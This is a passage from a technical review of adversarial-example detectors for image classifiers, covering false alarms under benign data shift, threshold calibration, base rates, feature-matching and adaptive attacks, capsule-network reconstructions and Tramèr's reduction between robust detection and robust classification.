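Other detectors mistake different benign changes for attacks. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) looks for attacks on deepfake detectors by modifying each image and comparing how several detectors respond. Ordinary JPEG compression produced response patterns indistinguishable from those of attacks, while noise and blur produced less similar ones. The attacks were designed to survive JPEG compression, which may explain the resemblance.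 On a test set meant to represent real use, the method flagged 10.5% of the benign images with an estimated JPEG quality between 80 and 90.

A milder shift caused less trouble in *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026). The paper used CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of photographs of the same ten classes as CIFAR-10, as the benign shift. Its detector compares the features of a batch of images with those of a clean reference set, rather than reconstructing them. It measures how widely the features spread and how they vary under added noise.

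With batches of 50 images, the two measures flagged 9.75% and 7.77% of the CIFAR-10.1 batches and every PGD batch. With thresholds set to allow false alarms on 1% of the CIFAR-10.1 batches, they caught 99.93% and 99.57% of the PGD batches. The effects of natural variation and an attack can therefore differ enough in size for a threshold to separate them. But 50 images provide much more evidence than one, and Zhou and colleagues point out that their test detects a difference between distributions, whatever its cause.

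Researchers also disagree about whether corrupted images count as benign. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) includes natural corruptions in a list of attacks, whereas Lee and colleagues' procedure treats noisy images as normal. Flagging every corrupted image is therefore correct under the first convention but an error under the second.

### Attacks compared with unfamiliar images

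Lee and colleagues tested a detector on both attacks and images from other datasets. It measures the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class at several layers and combines the results. The table shows the AUROC in percent for classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, with the detector tuned only on FGSM examples.

| Input to detect | DenseNet | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 97.6 | 95.5 |
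| Photographs of other objects (TinyImageNet) | 98.8 | 99.0 |
| Photographs of scenes (LSUN) | 99.2 | 99.5 |
| BIM attack | 99.51 | 98.91 |
| Carlini-Wagner attack | 87.95 | 93.90 |
| DeepFool attack | 83.42 | 78.06 |

The detector separated ordinary photographs of scenes from CIFAR-10 images much better than it separated DeepFool attacks from CIFAR-10 images. An operator who investigated the highest scores first could therefore see harmless but unfamiliar pictures before many attacks. The comparison is inexact because the normal inputs in the attack tests also included noisy images. The detector also used Mahalanobis distance rather than reconstruction error, but both scores measure how much an input's features differ from benign ones, and neither identifies the cause.

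### What a benign threshold guarantees

The threshold rule that Yun and colleagues use takes the score at position $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ among $n$ sorted benign calibration scores. Its guarantee of an FPR of at most $\alpha$ requires the calibration scores and the future benign score to be exchangeable, which means that their joint distribution stays the same if they swap places. The future score is then equally likely to have any of the $n+1$ ranks, and it causes a false alarm only if its rank is above $k$. Without ties, the probability is

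$$\frac{n+1-k}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

With 999 calibration images and a target of 1%, $k$ is 990, and 10 of the 1,000 possible ranks cause an alarm. The developer has to finalize the detector before scoring the calibration images. If the reconstructor had trained on them, their errors would probably be lower than those of new images, and the threshold would be too low.

The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, so the threshold from a particular set can miss the target. Yun and colleagues drew 100 calibration sets of each size and used a target FPR of 5%. With 100 images per set, the measured FPR averaged 5.25% but exceeded 8.32% for about one set in 20. With 1,000 images per set, it averaged 5.31% and exceeded 6.20% for about one set in 20.

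The guarantee is also an average over all benign inputs. A detector with an FPR of 1% could flag every member of a group that makes up 0.5% of the inputs and still meet its target. Rare but valid examples are especially at risk, and none of the experiments above measures their FPR separately. A developer could test for this by collecting extra examples from each rare group and calculating that group's FPR.

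A shift in the data breaks exchangeability. If fog raises the errors, a foggy image is more likely than a calibration image to have one of the highest ranks, and the FPR can rise above $\alpha$, to as high as 1. A new threshold helps only once the operator knows that conditions have changed. It can be hard to tell from the alarms alone whether the cause is sudden fog or a wave of attacks. If the operator recalibrates during the attacks, the detector may then classify them as normal.

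### When attacks are rare

Even without a shift, most alarms can be false. Suppose one input in 10,000 is an attack, and the detector catches 95% of attacks at an FPR of 1%. A million inputs then contain 100 attacks and 999,900 benign inputs. The detector flags 95 attacks and 9,999 benign inputs, so the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{95}{95 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.94\%.$$

Such a detector can have a very high AUROC, about 99.75% if benign and attack scores follow normal distributions with equal variance. Lowering the FPR to 0.01% would reduce the detection rate to about 60%, and most alarms would still be false, with about 100 false alarms and 60 real ones. The calibration rule would also need at least 9,999 benign images to set this threshold, almost as many as in the whole CIFAR-10 test set.

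False alarms also reduce the accuracy of the whole system. Yun and colleagues count a benign image as handled correctly if the classifier labels it correctly and the detector does not flag it. They count an attacked image as handled correctly if the classifier labels it correctly or the detector flags it. The table gives the results for FGSM with a limit of 8.

| System | Benign images handled correctly | Attacked images handled correctly |
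|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 92.49% | 25.75% |
| With detector, FPR 1% | 91.77% | 71.43% |
| With detector, FPR 5% | 88.53% | 91.54% |
| With detector, FPR 10% | 84.60% | 97.26% |

At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector lowers accuracy by 0.72 points on benign images and raises it by 45.68 points on attacked ones. It improves overall accuracy only if more than about 1.6% of inputs are attacks. If one input in 10,000 is an attack, the classifier is more accurate without the detector. But this calculation weights every mistake equally, and a missed attack on a face recogniser at a border may do far more harm than an unnecessary manual check.

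### Flagging anything unfamiliar

Defenders of these detectors can reply that an operator should know about any unfamiliar input. Lee and colleagues treat detecting both attacks and out-of-distribution inputs as a basic requirement for using a classifier safely, because neural networks can be highly confident about inputs far from their training data. If a classifier of animals and vehicles receives a picture of a house number, any label it gives is wrong, so an alarm is useful even without an attack.

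This reply means giving up the fifth claim. The detector becomes a test for unfamiliar inputs, and an alarm no longer implies that someone has tampered with the input. The operator may need to use another sensor or a human check for a foggy image, but block the sender and look for related attempts after an attack.

A false alarm is most useful when the classifier is likely to get the flagged input wrong, but not all false alarms are of this kind. In the noise test by Yun and colleagues, every image kept its original predicted class, yet the detector flagged 17.51% of the images with the strongest noise at a target false-alarm rate of 5%. The classifier labelled about 92% of clean test images correctly, so most of the predictions the detector rejected were probably correct.

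## Altered inputs whose features look normal

A standard attack aims only to produce a wrong label. When it also pushes features off the normal set, this could be because any small change that fools the network must do so, or because the attack had no reason to avoid it. The sixth claim in the argument for detection is that an attacker who knows about the detector cannot fool the network without causing a large reconstruction error. This claim is true only if the first explanation is correct. Evidence from 2016 already suggests that it is not correct for a single layer.

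### One image with another's features

In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) took pairs of photographs, a source and a guide, and looked for a small change to the source that would bring its features at one layer close to the guide's. The change was at most 10 on the 0-to-255 colour scale, and the guide was not visible in the altered picture. Most tests used FC7, a late layer with 4,096 values in CaffeNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet.

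On average, the altered image's features ended up 12% as far from the guide's as the source's had been, or 32% with a limit of 5. The search ignored class labels, but the network assigned the altered image the guide's class in 95 of 100 pairs and never assigned it the source's.

The remaining 12% could still point off the manifold, so Sabour and colleagues also measured how typical the altered features were.

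- **Shared neighbours.** They found the three benign images with the closest features, leaving out the guide. In 71% of cases these were exactly the guide's own three nearest neighbours, and in 95% at least two matched.
- **Rank.** They ranked the images of a class by average distance to their three nearest neighbours. The altered image and its guide differed by a median of about 6 percentile points.
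- **Local likelihood.** They fitted a Gaussian model, probabilistic PCA, to 15 of the guide's 20 nearest neighbours. The model explained the altered features well.
- **Angular consistency.** They compared the directions from the altered features to nearby benign ones with the directions from the guide. The results closely resembled those for local likelihood, without assuming that the manifold is locally flat.

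Local likelihood is the closest of the four to a reconstruction error. Probabilistic PCA assumes the same small variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction perpendicular to a plane, and here the plane passes through the guide. Let $t$ be the distance of the altered features from the plane and $\Delta L$ their log-likelihood minus the guide's. Movement along the plane can only lower the likelihood further, so

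$$t^2 \le -2\sigma^2 \Delta L.$$

An altered input whose likelihood is close to the guide's must therefore have a small residual. But a plane fitted to only 15 points in a space of 4,096 dimensions is crude. The results of Sabour and colleagues suggest that reconstruction error at the targeted layer would be normal, but they did not train a reconstructor to measure it.

By contrast, when attacks aimed only for a wrong label, the Gaussian model around the nearest benign neighbour fitted their features poorly. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) also concluded that the features of adversarial images were inconsistent with those of real images, although most were closer to the target class than the two classes were to each other on average. At a single late layer, abnormal features therefore seem to be a by-product of attacks that weren't designed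 to avoid them.

The relation between layers is harder to assess. Sabour and colleagues compared the units active for each altered image with those active for its source. The table gives the number of units active for both images as a share of those active for either image.

| Layer of CaffeNet | Feature matching | Wrong label only |
|---|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | 78% | 94% |
| Third convolutional layer | 60% | 85% |
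| Fifth convolutional layer | 33% | 70% |
| FC7 | 12% | 39% |

After feature matching, the first-layer features still largely resembled the source's, while the FC7 features resembled the guide's. A detector that predicts early features from late ones could detect this mismatch. However, the search targeted only one layer and did not try to keep the relation between layers normal, so the mismatch may be a by-product too.

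Feature matching was less reliable on small or hand-drawn images. For some MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, Sabour and colleagues had to allow changes so large that traces of the guide image became visible. Many detector experiments use these datasets and may therefore make evasion look harder than it is on ordinary photographs.

The effect doesn't depend on what the network has learned, since networks with random orthonormal weights gave almost the same distances at FC7. The linear explanation proposed by Goodfellow and colleagues doesn't account for it either. When Sabour and colleagues replaced the network with its linear approximation around the source, the features moved at most about a fifth of the way to the guide's.

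### Where theories place adversarial examples

An altered image may lie off the manifold of natural images even if its features look normal. Several theories disagree about whether such images lie off the manifold, and they make different predictions for reconstruction error.

In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) argued that adversarial examples can lie on the data manifold. They trained classifiers to tell which of two concentric high-dimensional spheres a point was on. An altered point that stays on its own sphere is as valid an input as the original.

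In a high-dimensional space, even rare errors lie close to almost every point. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 0.1% of a sphere of radius 1 in a 500-dimensional space. The errors are farthest from the other points, on average, if they form a single round cap. Even then, a typical point is only about 0.14 from the cap's edge, while two random points are about 1.41 apart.

Some altered inputs that a model misclassifies are also possible benign inputs, so their features at every layer, and the relations between those features, are benign too. Neither same-layer nor cross-layer reconstruction can flag these inputs without also flagging normal data. *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (Qin, Frosst and colleagues, 2019) warns for this reason that estimating the data distribution might not be enough on its own to detect adversarial inputs.

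The argument is weaker if the image manifold has few dimensions. In a 20-dimensional space, a typical point is about 0.67 from the edge of the same cap, which is almost half the distance between two random points. Ansuini and colleagues estimated 12 to 25 dimensions for the last hidden layers of image classifiers, though such estimates can be too low.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2019) uses generative models to approximate the manifold of image data. It finds that ordinary attacks move images off this manifold, but that adversarial examples also exist on it. It treats these on-manifold examples as generalisation errors, like a classifier's mistakes on new test images. If so, reconstruction error should detect many ordinary attacks but miss those that stay on the manifold.

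In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute adversarial examples to patterns that help predict the class but that small changes can alter. They altered images to make a network predict a wrong class, labelled the images with that class and trained a new network on them. The new network classified unaltered images with accuracy well above chance, so the changes must have contained real information about the wrong class.

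This theory doesn't predict how far an altered image lies from the manifold. If a late layer mostly encodes fragile patterns, the image's features at that layer could resemble those of an ordinary member of the wrong class and have a low reconstruction error. But the image also keeps the robust patterns of its original class, such as the outline of a cat. Benign data rarely combines fragile patterns of one class with robust patterns of another, so the combination could raise the error at a layer that encodes both or between layers that encode them separately.

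Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) take the opposing view in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*. They argue that training first brings the decision boundary close to the image manifold and then bends it in shallow dimples around the training images. The shortest path across the boundary is therefore nearly perpendicular to the manifold, and an attack that stays on the manifold needs a much larger change. If they are right, small attacks should move an image clearly off the manifold in pixel space, and attacks that stay on it should change the image visibly.

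However, a network can map an image with unnatural pixels to ordinary late features, as the results on feature matching suggest. The dimpled manifold model could therefore describe image space accurately and still give little reason to expect a detector at a late layer to work.

Later detector experiments do not clearly favour any of these theories. Wójcik and colleagues found only partial support for their similar hypothesis that, as perturbations grow, they move inputs mainly away from the manifold.

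### Attacks that take the detector into account

Carlini and Wagner (2017) studied ten detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* and concluded that the properties researchers had believed intrinsic to adversarial examples are not in fact intrinsic.

More recently, Yun and colleagues measured the robust accuracy of their fused detector, which combines Recovery Testing of the hidden layers with Logit-layer Testing of the output. Robust accuracy is the share of attacked inputs that either the classifier still labels correctly or the detector flags. In the adaptive tests, they measured it only on images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack.

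The table gives the robust accuracy of ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 under Orthogonal-PGD, an adaptive attack. The smaller perturbation limit is 0.01 on a 0-to-1 scale, or about 2.5 on a 0-to-255 scale.

| Detector | Limit 0.01, FPR 5% | Limit 0.01, FPR 50% | Limit 8/255, FPR 5% | Limit 8/255, FPR 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fused detector | 75.40% | 99.58% | 33.70% | 80.77% |
| BEYOND | 88.38% | 98.81% | 13.80% | 48.20% |

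With the larger limit and a false positive rate (FPR) of 5%, the fused detector flagged 99% of PGD images made without knowledge of it, but its robust accuracy under the adaptive attack was only 33.7%. Four other detectors in the comparison fell to 0%.

Random flagging is a useful baseline because a detector that flags 5% of all inputs at random catches 5% of attacks, whatever the attacker knows. The fused detector performs well above this baseline. With the larger limit and an FPR of 50%, BEYOND catches slightly fewer attacks than random flagging would, so the attack made many altered images look more normal than the median benign image.

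The 2026 version of the paper includes a newer end-to-end attack. Under this attack, the fused detector's robust accuracy was 20.72% to 23.39%, depending on the attack's settings, again with a limit of 8 and an FPR of 5%. Adding Yun and colleagues' ATC component raised it to 93.32% to 93.57%. That result is for the combined system, so it does not show that the reconstruction error itself became harder to evade.

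Yun and colleagues also tested each score against attacks aimed directly at it. The next table gives the robust accuracy at an FPR of 50%, where flagging inputs at random would achieve at least 50%.

| Score attacked and used for detection | Orthogonal-PGD | End-to-end attack |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery Testing | 56.17% | 75.56% |
| Logit-layer Testing | 55.30% | 46.48% |
| Fused score | 80.77% | 68.53% |

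Orthogonal-PGD was more effective against Recovery Testing alone, and the end-to-end attack was more effective against the other two scores. Each figure is therefore an upper limit on robust accuracy against the best possible attack. The lowest result for Recovery Testing is about 6 points above the random baseline. At an FPR of 5%, its robust accuracy under Orthogonal-PGD was 17.20%, compared with at least 5% for random flagging. An attacker who knows about the reconstruction error can therefore usually, but not always, evade detection on this network.

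### Whether the two tests conflict

In the 2025 version, Yun and colleagues argued that an attacker would struggle to pass both of their tests, because keeping the hidden layers consistent tends to make the output less stable, and vice versa. The results seemed to fit this argument, since robust accuracy under Orthogonal-PGD was about 17% with either test alone and 33.7% with both.

In the 2026 version, Yun and colleagues tested this explanation directly by calculating, for 1,000 successful PGD examples, the direction of pixel change that advances each of the attacker's aims fastest. The cosine of the angle between two such directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if perpendicular and −1 if opposite.

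| Pair of aims | Median cosine | Middle half of the values | Share below zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evade Recovery Testing and evade Logit-layer Testing | −0.053 | −0.160 to 0.130 | 58.1% |
| Cause a wrong label and evade Logit-layer Testing | 0.088 | −0.171 to 0.194 | 40.7% |
| Cause a wrong label and evade Recovery Testing | −0.762 | −0.846 to −0.651 | 99.8% |

The two tests therefore don't consistently oppose each other. For some images the directions conflict slightly, and for others they agree slightly.

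Fusing the tests can help even if getting past one doesn't make it harder to get past the other, because the attacker has to get past both. If an attack gets past each test 83% of the time and the two outcomes are independent, it gets past both about 69% of the time. Robust accuracy would then be about 31%, close to the measured 33.7%. This comparison is rough, since two separate tests that each flag 5% of benign inputs could together flag up to 10%.

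Causing a wrong label conflicts with evading Recovery Testing, which gives the sixth claim some support. Near an ordinary adversarial example, the change that lowers the recovery score fastest also tends to restore the correct label.

But a gradient describes only the area close to a point, and the PGD attack that produced these examples ignored the detector. On clean images, the median cosine for the same pair was only −0.031, so the conflict is not a general property of inputs to this network. The low robust accuracy also shows that most adaptive attacks succeeded despite the conflict.

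### When evasion changes what the image shows

Defenders can also reply that an attacker may have to make visible changes to the input to evade detection. The best evidence for this comes from Qin and colleagues, who studied capsule networks. In these networks, units are grouped into capsules, each of which outputs a vector. Each capsule in the last layer represents one class, and its vector describes how an object of that class appears in the image, for example its position or slant.

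A decoder reconstructs the image from the predicted class's vector alone. The detector flags the image if its distance from the reconstruction exceeds the 95th percentile for benign validation images, which gives a false positive rate of 5%.

Suppose an attack makes the network label a picture of a 7 as a 0. The decoder then receives only the vector for 0, from which it has learned to draw zeros. If it still draws a zero, the altered picture must also look like a zero to be close to the reconstruction.

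Qin and colleagues also tested two convolutional networks with decoders. One reconstructed the image from units assigned to the predicted class, and the other used the whole second-to-last layer. The table gives the share of attacked images that fooled the network and went undetected. The first number is for standard PGD, and the second is for a version also optimized for low reconstruction error. The attacks were untargeted, so any wrong class counted as fooling the network.

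| Dataset | Capsule network | Convolutional, predicted class only | Convolutional, whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0% / 37.9% | 0% / 87.7% | 0% / 70.5% |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 51% / 75.5% | 24% / 86.0% | 34% / 90.0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 68% / 97.5% | 89% / 99.5% | 92% / 99.9% |

On MNIST, no standard PGD images both fooled a network and went undetected, but many adaptive ones did. The capsule network did best against the adaptive attack on every dataset, but judged by detection rate alone, even it failed on SVHN.

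The undetected images themselves support the defenders' reply better. Qin and colleagues showed a random sample of undetected SVHN images from attacks with the target label 0. For the capsule network, many did look like zeros. If an image now shows a zero, the label 0 is arguably correct, and failing to flag the image is not a mistake.

On FashionMNIST, attacks on the capsule network also succeeded more often when the original and target classes look similar. Most attempts to change the label of an ankle boot failed, and the successful ones changed it to sandal or sneaker. Attacks on shirts succeeded more often, with T-shirts, pullovers, dresses and coats as the targets. The two convolutional networks did not show this pattern.

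The evidence is limited because Qin and colleagues judged the resemblance by eye, and they noted that some undetected images still looked like their original class. The SVHN sample also allowed changes of 25 on the 0-to-255 scale, about three times the common limit of 8, which leaves more room for visible changes. Qin and colleagues expect the method to work less well on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, because pictures with the same content can differ greatly in their pixels and the class vector would have to describe the background as well as the object.

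The reply is also weaker for detectors that reconstruct hidden features. The capsule detector compares pixels, so evading it tends to change the picture. Recovery Testing and Layer Regression compare features instead, and feature matching can make a picture's late features resemble another image's without changing how the picture looks. DAFAR reconstructs the picture, but without using the predicted class. In this respect, it is closer to the convolutional networks, whose undetected images did not generally resemble the target class.

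### What robust detection would imply

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) gives a more general reason to doubt very high robust accuracies. He treats the classifier and detector as one system that either labels an input or rejects it. The system is robust on a clean image $x$ at distance $\varepsilon$ if it labels $x$ correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every other input within $\varepsilon$ of $x$.

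Tramèr proves that anyone with such a system can build a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance $\varepsilon/2$. For an input $\hat{x}$, the new classifier works as follows.

1. If the original system accepts $\hat{x}$, return its label.
2. If it rejects $\hat{x}$, search all inputs within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that it accepts, and return that input's label.

Suppose an attacker has moved $x$ by at most $\varepsilon/2$ to reach $\hat{x}$. The search must find something, because $x$ itself is within range and the system accepts it. Any accepted input $x'$ that the search finds satisfies

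$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon,$$

so the system must label it correctly. The same reasoning explains why a code that can detect a certain number of transmission errors can correct half as many. Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at $\varepsilon/2$ yields a detector robust at $\varepsilon$, although the resulting detector may reject more clean images.

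A claim of 90% robustness with a detector at a limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 therefore implies a classifier with 90% robustness at 4/255. The best classifier Tramèr cites at that limit, trained without extra data, reached about 79%. He applied this check to 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 implied classifiers far beyond the state of the art. None of the papers on these detectors claimed such a breakthrough, and later attacks completely broke many of the detectors.

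The new classifier is usually impractical because the search in its second step is intractable for a deep network. The theorem therefore allows for good detectors without equally good practical classifiers. Tramèr replies that researchers know of no way to use extra computation to make classifiers more robust, and that growing evidence suggests the obstacle is a shortage of data. His construction needs no more training data than the original detector, so he considers a strong claim about detection as surprising as the corresponding claim about classification.

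The reduction applies only to robustness against every attack within the limit. If a detector catches 99% of the attacks that weren't designed to evade it, nothing follows about robust classification. The detector can still be useful against such attacks, but its score is not evidence for the sixth claim.

The fused detector's 33.7% also implies nothing surprising, because even if no attack could lower it, the theorem would guarantee that the corresponding classifier is robust at 4/255 on at most about a third of images.

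Suppose the system with ATC kept its result of more than 93% against every attack, and also accepted and correctly labeled 88.53% of clean images, as the fused detector did at the same FPR. If the classifier alone is right on 92.49% of clean images, the system would be robust on at least 82% of images at 8/255. That would imply that a classifier with 82% robustness at 4/255 exists, which is more than the 79% that Tramèr cites. The result therefore needs testing against many more attacks before anyone treats it as the system's true robustness.
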